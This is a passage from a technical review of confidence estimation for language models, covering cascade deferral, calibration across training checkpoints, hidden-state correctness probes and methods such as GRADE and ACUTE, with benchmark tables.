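Results for real systems vary just as much. *System Switch* (2026) describes fast decision models that answer 600 questions drawn from games and defer some of them to a slower reasoning model. With one fast model, deferring the 30% of questions on which it was least confident raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.75. This was 0.15 better than deferring at random and close to the accuracy of a perfect choice of which questions to defer. When the answer options were shuffled, the gain over random deferral fell to 0.07. For two other fast models, which were the most accurate without special training, deferring by confidence was no better than deferring at random.

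*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for stated confidence in marking students' work. Sending the small Claude model's doubtful decisions to a large one cost 76% less than using the large model for every decision. For Gemini, where the small model's confidence was uninformative, escalation left a measurable loss in agreement. The confidence thresholds for escalation came from the same data as the results, so real savings may be lower.

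### When the small model's confidence is enough

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) worked out the best possible rule for a cascade, in which a small model runs first and may hand over to a large one. Let p_S(x) and p_L(x) be the chances that the small and large models answer question x correctly, and let c be the cost of running the large model, measured in the same units as accuracy. Handing over gains p_L(x) − p_S(x) on average, so the system should do it exactly when

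p_L(x) − p_S(x) > c.

A confidence threshold, which uses only p_S(x), works as well as the best rule if ranking questions by p_S gives the same order as ranking them by p_S − p_L. This holds, for example, when the large model has the same chance of being right on every question.

Escalating the questions on which a small model is least confident can work worse than escalating a random selection, even when the small model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half the questions concern obscure facts, which the small model gets right 20% of the time and the large one 30%. On the other half, the small model is right 50% of the time and the large one 90%. If the system can escalate half the questions and picks those with the lowest confidence, it escalates the obscure ones, and overall accuracy rises from 35% to 40%. Escalating the easier half would raise it to 55%, and escalating a random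 half would raise it to 47.5%.

Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated three such failures with image classifiers.

- When the large model was a specialist in dogs, low confidence kept sending it pictures of other things.
- When some classes had random labels in training, confidence wasted escalations on images that neither model could classify.
- When some classes were rare in training but common in testing, the large model coped better with the rare ones, and the small model's confidence didn't reflect this.

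For factual questions, ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers would have much the same effect as the random labels.

The remedy is to train a small network that uses the small model's output to predict the difference between the two models' results. This network worked better than confidence in these three situations, but added little when both models were good generalists. It also overfitted when the large model was only partly specialised, because the difference between the models was hard to predict.

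Bouchard provides a comparable test with language models, covering five confidence scores computed from token probabilities and four trained scores. Two of the trained scores predict whether the current model is right, and two predict how much the next model would improve on it, as Jitkrittum and colleagues recommend. The table shows the gain in percentage points from using two models instead of the best single model with the same budget, averaged over budgets. Each column uses the best score of its kind.

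| Questions | Token probabilities | Trained to predict correctness | Trained to predict improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| TriviaQA | 6.50 | 6.61 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.81 | 2.44 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 7.45 | 7.79 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.09 | 5.98 | 7.32 |

A score trained to predict correctness beat the best token-probability score on only one of the five benchmarks, TriviaQA, by 0.11 points. A score trained to predict improvement from escalating did so on three, by up to 0.70 points. The comparison slightly favors token probability, because its result is the best of five scores and each trained result is the best of two. Still, the results suggest that a developer training a score for this decision should train it to predict the benefit of escalating rather than whether the model knows the answer.

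### The cap set by initial errors

Escalation can raise accuracy only by correcting wrong answers, however good the confidence score is. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) uses this limit to show that some experiments can't succeed. In one test, a DeepSeek model got 4 of 60 arithmetic problems wrong, so replacing its doubtful answers could raise accuracy by at most 6.7 percentage points.

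The usual significance test for such comparisons counts only the questions whose result changes. To reach p < 0.05, it needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, because 2 × (½)⁶ = 0.03. Four corrections would give p = 0.125, so even a perfect gate could not have produced a significant result. Three of Sethi's controllers could replace an answer that failed a check, but none did so on any of the 60 problems, so their results can't show whether replacing answers helps.

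Having many errors to correct isn't enough either. Let e be the share of escalated answers that are wrong, r the share of those that escalation fixes, and h the share of escalated right answers that it spoils. Sethi shows that escalation is worthwhile only if

e · r − (1 − e) · h > c,

where c is the cost of each escalation in units of accuracy. In a text-based household game, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model failed 19 of 30 tasks. A check that reworded the prompt and measured agreement ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.990. Yet acting on that score did not change the outcome of a single task, and in a larger run it took 4.3 times as many model calls for the same successes. The score could identify failures, but new samples from the same small model didn't fix them.

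A better estimate of the model's knowledge mainly raises e, while r and h depend on how well the extra reasoning or the larger model answers the question. The cap also applies only to gains in accuracy over the first answer. When the alternative is to reason about every question, a gate can be useful even if it corrects no additional answers, because it can keep nearly the same accuracy with less computation, as the margin did for GPT-OSS-20B.

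## Following what a model knows as its training continues

Developers often keep training a model after they have tested its confidence scores. The model then learns some facts and loses others, so a score that matched the old version's knowledge may not match the new one's. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) study this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* using checkpoints, copies of a model's parameters saved during training. They call confidence persistently calibrated if it keeps matching the model's knowledge as that knowledge changes, without new labels or retraining at each step.

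### Question difficulty as a confounder

A confidence score can have a high AUROC without tracking what a particular model knows. In the earlier two-group example, a score based only on a question's group has an AUROC of 0.81. If further training raised accuracy on the harder group from 30% to 90%, that score would still be low for those questions.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) lists several ways a question can help predict whether a model will answer it correctly. A model that guesses on two-option questions gets half of them right. A model may be good at science and bad at history, so a question's subject helps predict errors. Some datasets count only one of several right answers as correct, such as "physics" for Daniel Bernoulli's field.

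One proposed method estimates how well a predictor would do with information about the question alone, then subtracts that from its performance when it also has information about the model. The difference is what the information about the model adds. This can understate how much the model's state reveals, because the two kinds of information overlap. Obscure questions, for example, are hard largely because models haven't stored the answers, and the subtraction attributes all of that shared information to the question.

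### Knowledge contrast sets

Wang and colleagues instead keep the question the same and change the model. For two checkpoints, the knowledge contrast set contains every question that one answers correctly and the other incorrectly. Suppose an early checkpoint names the Senegal as the river through Bamako, with confidence 0.45, and a later one names the Niger, with confidence 0.70 (both numbers are made up). The Niger is right, so the question belongs to the set. A score based only on the question's difficulty would give both answers the same confidence.

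Selecting questions this way makes calibrated confidence look wrong. If two checkpoints each have an independent 80% chance of being right on every question, 80% is the correct confidence. But on the questions where exactly one is right, each is right only half the time. Wang and colleagues therefore convert the two confidences, p₁ and p₂, into the chance that each answer is the right one, given that exactly one is:

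p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)] for the first answer, and the rest for the second.

For the Bamako question, this gives 0.135/0.52 = 0.26 for the Senegal and 0.385/0.52 = 0.74 for the Niger. Two confidences of 0.8 become 0.5 each. The formula assumes that the two results are independent, which is doubtful because the later checkpoint was trained further from the earlier one. Wang and colleagues got similar results when they fitted a conversion to the data instead.

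The AUROC on the contrast set compares right and wrong answers using these converted values. Any score that gives both checkpoints the same confidence gets exactly 0.5. However, a score can do well by favouring the later checkpoint, which is usually the right one. Between 40% of the way through training and the end, the smaller model in the study began answering 527 TriviaQA questions correctly and stopped answering 226 correctly. Always trusting the later checkpoint would give the right answer on 70% of these 753 questions. Averaged over pairs of checkpoints, this rule has an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.78, depending on the model and dataset.

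Wang and colleagues therefore also report a balanced measure. They compute how often the right answer has the higher confidence, separately for gained and lost questions, and average the two rates. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure, as does always trusting the later checkpoint.

Even an ideal estimate of what the model knows would probably fall short of 100%. Over the last tenth of its training, the same model began answering 289 questions correctly and stopped answering 249 others correctly, while its accuracy rose by less than one point. Many of these changes probably happened because two candidate answers had nearly equal probabilities and switched order. In such cases, the model's knowledge barely changed, so its confidence shouldn't change much either.

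### The models and methods

Wang and colleagues studied Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Marin 8B, whose developers publish checkpoints. They trained estimators on Olmo checkpoints from 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through pretraining and tested them on those from 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. For Marin, they trained on the first three of six checkpoints and tested on the last three. TriviaQA and Jeopardy, a set of quiz-show clues, each supplied about 5,000 questions for training and 5,000 for testing. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and a human check of 100 of its grades found errors only where the reference answer was incomplete.

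They compared three main ways to estimate confidence.

- Self-consistency used beam search, which keeps the ten most probable answers as it generates. A second model grouped answers with the same meaning, and the confidence was the total probability of the top group. This takes much more computation than generating one answer, so it isn't free confidence.
- The early estimator was a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, trained to make the model state its confidence from 0 to 9. Its training used labelled answers from the early checkpoints only.
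- The oracle was the same kind of adapter trained on the checkpoints used for testing. It learned from other questions and never saw the test answers.

This oracle is therefore only a trained estimator, and other methods sometimes beat it. The study doesn't report the mean log-probability of a single answer, so its results are only indirect evidence about that measure of confidence.

All the checkpoints come from pretraining, before the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. They may also differ from finished models. *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints from the middle of a long training run did worse than models fully trained on the same amount of text.

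### Results on all questions and on changed ones

The table gives the AUROC on all test questions and on the contrast sets.

| Questions | Model | All: self-consistency | All: early estimator | All: oracle | Contrast: self-consistency | Contrast: early estimator | Contrast: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Olmo 3 7B | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.733 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| TriviaQA | Marin 8B | 0.897 | 0.834 | 0.901 | 0.823 | 0.806 | 0.840 |
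| TriviaQA | Olmo 3 32B | 0.903 | 0.860 | 0.898 | 0.808 | 0.688 | 0.827 |
| Jeopardy | Olmo 3 7B | 0.873 | 0.871 | 0.888 | 0.741 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| Jeopardy | Marin 8B | 0.886 | 0.834 | 0.890 | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.825 |
| Jeopardy | Olmo 3 32B | 0.893 | 0.860 | 0.894 | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.840 |

For Marin on Jeopardy, self-consistency nearly matches the oracle on the full question set (0.886 against 0.890) but is well behind on the contrast set (0.760 against 0.825). Across the six rows, the oracle's lead over self-consistency ranges from −0.005 to 0.015 on the full question sets and from 0.017 to 0.114 on the contrast sets. The smallest contrast-set leads are on TriviaQA, at 0.017 for Marin and 0.019 for the larger Olmo.

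The two results are compatible because contrast sets are small. The 753 questions above are about 15% of the TriviaQA test set, so an estimator can improve a lot on them without changing the overall AUROC much.

### The copy and surrogate tests

Wang and colleagues tested how much of the overall AUROC requires information about the current model. They took an earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answers and assigned it to later checkpoints' answers to the same questions. With self-consistency on TriviaQA, these copied scores had an AUROC of 0.829 to 0.846 on all questions, only 0.05 to 0.07 below that of the later checkpoints' own scores. On the contrast sets, the AUROC was necessarily 0.5 because both answers got the same score.

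The test with copied scores shows that a high AUROC on all questions can't distinguish a score that follows the model as it changes from one that stopped being updated. It doesn't prove that self-consistency merely measures difficulty. The later checkpoint still knows most of the facts the earlier one knew, so an old score can be a good measure of old knowledge that happens to remain accurate.

A harder test uses the earlier checkpoint as a surrogate to score the later checkpoints' answers. For self-consistency, the surrogate's confidence in an answer is the probability it gives to answers with the same meaning. On the contrast sets, the later checkpoints' own self-consistency had a higher AUROC than the surrogate's in five of the six cases, while the early estimator beat its surrogate in only three.

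The surrogate can do well because a contrast-set question has two different answers, one of them right, so choosing between them is like answering a two-option question. A surrogate with some knowledge of geography can pick the Niger over the Senegal without any information about the model that gave either answer. Contrast sets therefore control for the difficulty of the question but not for the plausibility of the answer.

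The balanced measure further weakens the case for self-consistency. The table shows this measure for self-consistency, its surrogate, an outside judge described below, and the oracle.

| Questions | Model | Self-consistency | Surrogate | Outside judge | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Olmo 3 7B | 65% | 61% | 72% | 69% |
| TriviaQA | Marin 8B | 63% | 64% | 64% | 67% |
| TriviaQA | Olmo 3 32B | 68% | 64% | 67% | 69% |
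| Jeopardy | Olmo 3 7B | 67% | 65% | 76% | 75% |
| Jeopardy | Marin 8B | 67% | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Jeopardy | Olmo 3 32B | 66% | 66% | 69% | 74% |

For Marin on TriviaQA, self-consistency had a much higher contrast-set AUROC than its surrogate (0.823 versus 0.695), but the surrogate is slightly ahead here. Self-consistency's advantage came from higher confidence at the later checkpoints, which answered correctly more often. This is useful, because a model that has learned more should be more confident overall, but it is a weaker result than identifying which facts changed.

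### Judging answers from outside

If plausibility is enough to pick the right answer, one model may be able to judge another's answers without access to the other's internal state. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge by collecting answers from eight models, labelling each right or wrong, and fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to predict the label from the question and the answer.

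The first experiment tested whether models can predict their own results better than other models can. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B each learned to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly, and were about equally accurate (77.6% and 78.2%). When they also saw the answers, Qwen judged both its own and Llama's answers more accurately, probably because it knew more of the facts. The next section covers the separate question of whether a model's own hidden states give it an advantage.

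The generalized judge assessed Qwen3-8B's answers better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own answers, with an AUROC of 0.867 compared with 0.835. It also outperformed Llama 3 70B's P(True), at 0.849 compared with 0.584. That P(True) score is a weak baseline because it is barely above chance, and it doesn't show how the judge would compare with Llama's answer probability.

Judges transferred to new models more easily than to new kinds of questions. A judge trained on MMLU ranked TriviaQA answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, but its expected calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the other judge. Recalibrating the MMLU-trained judge on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its error to 0.031.

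Wang and colleagues ran a TriviaQA-trained version of this judge on their checkpoints. On all questions, self-consistency did better than the judge in every case, by 0.015 to 0.094. On the contrast sets, the judge roughly matched the oracle's AUROC for Olmo 3 7B but trailed it by 0.08 to 0.14 for the other two models. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the judge, Qwen3-8B, knew fewer of the contrast-set answers for these two stronger models, so it was less able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

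The balanced figures suggest a second cause, since there the judge trails the oracle by only 2 to 6 points for the two stronger models and matches or beats self-consistency in five of the six cases. The judge saw only the question and the answer, so it couldn't give later checkpoints higher scores just for being later, which the ordinary AUROC rewards most for Marin. Still, a fixed judge will know fewer of the relevant facts as the model it assesses improves. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) likewise reports that a detector's size seems to matter more than whether it shares hidden states with the model it judges.

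### Carrying a trained estimator forward

A developer could also train an estimator once and keep using it as the model changes. This worked better than the amount of change might suggest. For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, an adapter trained a tenth of the way through pretraining had an AUROC of 0.870 on the final checkpoint, compared with 0.885 for an adapter trained on that checkpoint. The reverse failed, with the final checkpoint's adapter scoring only 0.671 on the early checkpoint, compared with 0.860 for the early adapter.

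A possible explanation is that the features a model forms early tend to persist, while those it forms late don't exist in earlier checkpoints. Wang and colleagues also trained adapters on two checkpoints at once, with true labels for the earlier one and random labels for the later one. Performance generally collapsed on the later checkpoint but didn't drop on the earlier one. An estimator that works well on the current version of a model therefore may not work on the next.

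One remedy is to train a single adapter on several checkpoints, so that it must rely on features they share. For the early estimator, this raised the contrast-set AUROC for Marin from 0.642 to 0.806 on TriviaQA and from 0.562 to 0.759 on Jeopardy. The balanced measure rose from 62% to 70% on Jeopardy but stayed at 61% on TriviaQA, which makes the TriviaQA gain less impressive. For the two Olmo models, the AUROC changed by −0.002 to 0.029.

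The oracle's AUROC also rose, by up to 0.029, when the checkpoints shared one adapter instead of each having its own. For Olmo 3 7B on Jeopardy, about half of that gain remained when the shared adapter was trained on only one checkpoint's answers, so part of the benefit comes from training with several versions of the model's weights. On TriviaQA, the extra weights and extra answers raised the AUROC only in combination.

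Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, found mixed results on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Their probes predict from the question whether a checkpoint will succeed. A small network that read hidden states from many layers kept an AUROC of about 0.75 from an early Olmo 3 7B checkpoint to the last, while the AUROC of a LoRA probe fell from 0.67 to 0.57. The LoRA adapters in Wang and colleagues' study may have transferred better because they used each checkpoint's existing output layer, which early experiments had shown to be crucial, and because they were given the answer.

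Liu and colleagues scored their probes on all questions, so inherited knowledge could account for much of the stable AUROC. Another of their tests shows the problem more directly. They damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its parameters, which cut its average score from 0.498 to 0.292. The probe still ranked questions well, with an AUROC of 0.760, but its predicted average fell only from 0.516 to 0.456, less than a third of the real drop.

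### Biomedical questions

Training on the right version of a model gave the oracle little advantage over the early estimator when the questions came from a different field. Wang and colleagues applied the adapters trained on TriviaQA and Jeopardy to 2,719 biomedical questions from BioASQ. On the contrast sets, the oracle trained on TriviaQA beat the early estimator by 0.01 and 0.03 for the two Olmo models, but for Marin it scored 0.687, compared with 0.781 for the early estimator. The oracle trained on Jeopardy scored lower than the early estimator for Marin and the larger Olmo, reaching only 0.539 for Marin.

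But both kinds of trained estimator often beat self-consistency on the full biomedical set. The TriviaQA-trained oracle had an AUROC of 0.801 to 0.805 across the three models, compared with 0.736 to 0.751 for self-consistency, a much larger lead than on trivia. This may be partly because 1,029 of the questions ask for any one item from a list. Such questions lower self-consistency, as the headache question did earlier, while an adapter scores each answer by itself.

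### One fixed model or a series of versions

For a developer with one fixed model, the relevant measure is performance on all questions. Because the model won't change, using question difficulty to predict errors is legitimate as long as users ask the kinds of questions in the test. On trivia, the adapter trained on the right checkpoints improved on self-consistency by at most 0.015 AUROC, which hardly justifies labelling 5,000 answers. The labelling could still be worthwhile to reduce computation, since the adapter needs one short extra pass instead of a ten-answer search. The larger gains on BioASQ are a better reason, though the developer would need to check that they remain on questions with a single answer.

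If the model keeps changing, a score computed afresh from the current version is the safer default. On all questions, self-consistency beat the early estimator in all six cases, by up to 0.063. A developer who prefers a trained estimator would do better to retrain it for each version, using examples from several versions where possible.

Confidence thresholds may also need refitting as training continues. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, fine-tuned models on a series of tasks, mostly classification and multiple choice. For each question, they listed the options whose probability passed a threshold, set so that the list would include the right option about 90% of the time. In the most pronounced case, the share of Llama 3 8B's lists that included the right option fell from 92% to 61% after five tasks, though the model's accuracy changed by less than three points.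 On a mixed series of tasks, this share fell by 33.1 points with the old thresholds, but by only 1.8 points when the thresholds were refitted on 200 labelled examples per task.

Continued pretraining seems to disrupt confidence estimates less. Wang and colleagues fitted a recalibration curve for self-consistency on early checkpoints, and its expected calibration error stayed below 0.03 on later ones. The curve barely changed the contrast-set AUROC. Refitting an estimator doesn't always restore its performance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that, in a related task with reinforcement learning on code, a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint still fell to 0.792.

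Before relying on a score to show what a new version has learned, a developer can test the score on a contrast set, built by running the old and new versions on the same labelled questions. The test should include the balanced measure, because otherwise an estimator can look good by always scoring the newer version higher. The sample must also be fairly large. If 15% of results change between versions, 500 questions yield only 75 useful pairs. The share ordered correctly then has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is as large as most of the differences between methods in the study.

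## Predicting correct answers from a model's hidden states

Unlike the trained estimators in the previous section, which added weights to the model, a correctness probe leaves the model unchanged. Such a probe, like the one Phillips and colleagues tested, uses the model's hidden states to predict whether an answer is correct. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the model computes for every token at each layer. Token probabilities summarise the last of these lists as a prediction of the next word, so the hidden states could contain information about the model's knowledge that output confidence lacks. Finding that information requires answers labelled as correct or incorrect.

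### How to build a probe

Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, followed a typical procedure for factual questions.

1. They gave a model up to 10,000 questions from a dataset and kept its most probable answer to each.
2. They graded an answer as right if it contained any accepted form of the reference answer.
3. They recorded the hidden state h at the last token of the question, at every fifth layer.
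4. They fitted a logistic regression, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), choosing w and b so that p is high for questions the model got right and low for the others.
5. They split the questions into ten parts and tested each part with a probe fitted on the other nine.

This probe gives its estimate before the model writes anything. That would suit decisions about retrieval, where the time spent on a closed-book answer often cancelled the gain from using confidence. Other probes use hidden states from the finished answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) takes them from the answer's last token at the middle layer, while *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) averages them over all the answer's tokens.

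An after-answer probe can give different scores to two answers to the same question. If a model sometimes says "acetaminophen" and sometimes "ibuprofen", a before-answer probe has to give both the same score. In principle, this limitation doesn't matter when the model always chooses its most probable token, because the question then determines the answer.

### P(IK) and other early predictors

Estimating a model's knowledge before it answers goes back at least to Kadavath and colleagues, who trained an output layer to predict P(IK), the probability that the model would answer correctly, from the question alone. The layer learned from graded samples and partly generalised to other tasks, though its calibration was worse there. Its estimates also rose appropriately when the prompt included relevant source text, which made the question easier to answer.

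Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on hidden states in 2023, and Tamoyan and colleagues reported in 2025 that a simple linear function of hidden states could predict whether a model would recall a fact. Others doubted that such classifiers detect knowledge. Chi and colleagues found in 2025 that when a model retrieves the wrong fact, its hidden states look like those behind a correct answer. The studies by Seo and Xiao described earlier gave a different reason for doubt, because features of the question, or a judge outside the model, predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did.

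### A model's own states and another model's

If a model's hidden states contain information about its knowledge that other models lack, a probe trained on them should be better at predicting whether the model will answer correctly than a probe trained on another model's hidden states. To test this for Llama, for example, Ashuach and colleagues ran each question through several models and trained a separate probe on each model's hidden states, using the grades of Llama's answers as labels for every probe.

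Across all questions, the outside probes did about as well as probes trained on the model's own hidden states. One reason is that two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that detects whether Gemma can answer also predicts Llama's result most of the time. Ashuach and colleagues therefore retested the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

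The table shows the AUROC of the own-state probe minus that of the best probe on another model's states, averaged over layers. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA contain factual questions, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Model that answered | Mintaka, all | TriviaQA, all | HotpotQA, all | Mintaka, disagreements | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
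| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.006 | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On all questions, only Gemma's own states had a significant advantage. Gemma's states were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' results, so their advantage may come from representing the questions better. On questions where the models disagreed, a model's own states had a significant advantage in 9 of the 12 factual comparisons. Using the best layer instead of the average raised the largest difference to 0.081, for Gemma on TriviaQA.

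The paper describes the factual advantage as about 5%. This is the share of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect score that the own-state probe closes, (own − other)/(1 − other), not five points of AUROC. The AUROCs can be calculated from the differences and these percentages. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the own-state probe scored about 0.75 on all questions but only 0.53 on the disagreements, where the best outside probe scored 0.50. In the other factual cases that allow the calculation, own-state probes scored roughly 0.49 to 0.57 on the disagreements. Own-state probes were therefore close to chance on the questions that most require information about the particular model.

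Testing on disagreements also lowers the outside probe's score. Suppose Gemma's hidden states perfectly revealed whether Gemma was right. A probe trained on them to predict Llama's results would predict success wherever Gemma succeeds. It would be right on the 80% of questions where the models agree but wrong on every disagreement, giving it an AUROC of 0 on that subset. The outside model's private information therefore hurts the outside probe there, although Ashuach and colleagues argue that it can't be used. The measured gap combines the benefit of the model's own signal with the harm from the other model's. It is still evidence of model-specific information, because neither effect could occur without it, but it overstates how much that information adds.

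The own-state probes had no such advantage in mathematics. On GSM1K, a set of arithmetic word problems, they did worse than the best outside probe by 0.011 to 0.025 on all questions. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can represent, while success in recall depends on what a particular model has stored. On factual questions, the own-state probes' advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15, which fits this explanation.

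The factual probes seem to have detected mostly familiarity with the things a question mentions. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns, the probes kept 75% of their AUROC above chance on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA and 54% on Mintaka. This explains why outside probes work, since a person or place that is obscure to one model is usually obscure to others. So when a commercial service doesn't expose its hidden states, developers could grade its answers and train a probe on an open model's states instead.

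Ashuach and colleagues did not compare their probes with answer probability. A model computes token probabilities from its own hidden states, so these probabilities are also model-specific and may already provide the small advantage found on the disagreements.

### The ceiling from repeated samples

When a model's answers vary between samples, even a perfect estimate of what it knows has an AUROC below 1, as the earlier two-group example showed. Shi and colleagues measured this shortfall on real questions. They sampled five answers from Qwen3.5-9B to each of 536 test questions and set one aside. Their reference score predicted whether that answer was correct, using only the grades of the other four.

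Shi and colleagues compared this reference with self-consistency and with a trained confidence head. The head consists of added weights and an output layer, which use the question, the model's written reasoning and the answer to estimate whether the answer is right. It is therefore closer to the adapters in the previous section than to a probe. It was trained on 348 labelled answers. They computed AUROC within each dataset and then averaged, so that no score could do well just by being higher on easier datasets. The shares for knowledge questions are calculated from their results.

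| Score | AUROC, overall | AUROC, knowledge | Share of ceiling, overall | Share of ceiling, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades of four other samples | 0.860 | 0.895 | 100% | 100% |
| Trained head | 0.728 | 0.738 | 63% | 60% |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 0.698 | 0.746 | 55% | 62% |
| Trained head without the reasoning text | 0.588 | 0.605 | 25% | 27% |

The shares match the formula (AUROC − 0.5)/(ceiling − 0.5), which counts only the improvement over chance. For the trained head, this is 0.228/0.360, or 63%. Relative to a perfect score of 1, the head's share would be 0.228/0.5, or 46%, because random variation in which answer the model samples would count as estimator error. This variation matters for this model, whose verdict changed between samples on 37.9% of the questions.

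The overall difference between the head and self-consistency was 0.030 (95% confidence interval −0.031 to 0.091), which is not statistically significant. The head needs a fifth of the computation, because self-consistency requires five answers. The head also did better where the model repeated the same mistake. On SHADE-Arena, a test of whether AI agents are secretly sabotaging a task, all five answers agreed on 62% of items. Self-consistency scored 0.560 there and the head scored 0.665, both far below the ceiling of 0.900.

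The ceiling is only approximate. Four samples give a noisy estimate of how reliably a model answers, which lowers the reference's score. In the two-group example, the true success rates give an AUROC of 0.81, while the grades of four samples would give about 0.79. A score that accounts for the particular answer could also exceed the ceiling.

More importantly, the reference uses the correct answers, so it gives low scores to errors that a model repeats every time, which an estimator may be unable to detect. The remaining gap of 0.13 between the trained head and the ceiling is therefore a generous estimate of how much a better method could add. The "knowledge" questions are also a poor test of simple recall, because they come from QuALITY, which supplies the passage to read, and GPQA, which consists of very hard science questions.

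Removing the written reasoning lowered the head's AUROC by 0.140. Much of the information the head had learned to use was therefore in text that anyone could read, rather than in the model's internal computation.

Shi and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on hidden states and compared them by Brier score (lower is better). A linear probe scored 0.198 before recalibration and 0.184 after, while self-consistency went from 0.222 to 0.197. The measure based on the model's outputs that did best after recalibration went from 0.255 to 0.187, so most of the probe's original lead over it came from better calibration.

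### GRADE

In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) claim larger gains from using gradients instead of hidden states. Gradients describe how the model's weights would have to change to reduce a given loss. Wang and colleagues argue that hidden states vary with many things unrelated to the fact in question, such as the length of the prompt and whether it includes a retrieved document.

Before the model answers, the loss is the entropy of the next-token distribution, while the after-answer version uses the negative log-probability of the model's own answer. At each layer, the method estimates how many dimensions the gradient effectively occupies by dividing the sum of its singular values by the largest one (the after-answer version squares them first). It then divides this estimate by the same quantity for the hidden states. A small neural network uses the ratios from all layers to predict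 whether the model can answer.

The ratio is meant to measure how much new knowledge the model would need relative to the knowledge the question activates. The evidence for this interpretation is weak, because the ratios themselves did not clearly separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The network had to use how they changed from layer to layer.

The table gives AUROCs for the three sets of factual questions. Unlike the entropy baseline, the hidden-state probe and both versions of GRADE need labels.

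| Questions | Model | Entropy of the answer | Hidden-state probe | GRADE, before answering | GRADE, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.643 | 0.793 | 0.888 | 0.841 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.616 | 0.704 | 0.814 | 0.802 |
| Natural Questions | Gemma 2 9B | 0.607 | 0.730 | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.691 | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.774 |
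| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.649 | 0.833 | 0.862 | 0.776 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 2 9B | 0.655 | 0.799 | 0.932 | 0.818 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.541 | 0.745 | 0.778 | 0.866 |
| HotpotQA | Gemma 2 9B | 0.538 | 0.855 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

GRADE outperforms entropy by a large margin, but this baseline is a weak measure of output confidence. It sums entropy over all tokens, so a long answer looks less certain than a short one regardless of what the model knows. Length-normalised log-probability avoids this problem and scored higher in Nguyen's tests on TriviaQA with models of similar size.

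The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each factual question and kept only questions that the model got right at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. This removed 8% to 13% of the questions in these datasets. The model was least consistent on the removed questions, so the remaining ones are probably easier for every method to classify.

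Self-consistency, which uses no labels, was a stronger competitor. In a comparison on Llama, it scored 0.830 on Natural Questions, 0.791 on TriviaQA and 0.825 on HotpotQA. The before-answer version of GRADE scored higher on Natural Questions and TriviaQA but lower on HotpotQA.

Wang and colleagues collected 500 questions to which the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. GRADE classified 72.6% of them as beyond the model's knowledge, compared with 67.5% for the hidden-state probe, 32.8% for entropy and 0% for self-consistency. But "beyond the model's knowledge" is the correct label for every question in this set, so a detector that rejected everything would score 100%. Self-consistency had to score 0% because the questions were chosen for their identical answers. The test shows that GRADE often rejects confident errors, but not that it can distinguish them from confident correct answers.

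### ACUTE

ACUTE trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on hidden states from the model's answer and on the answer's probability. Subramani and colleagues measured its usefulness by scoring it at all thresholds from 0 to 1. At threshold u, accepting a right answer earns 1 − u and rejecting a wrong one earns u. They divided the total at each threshold by what a correctness oracle would earn, then averaged the results.

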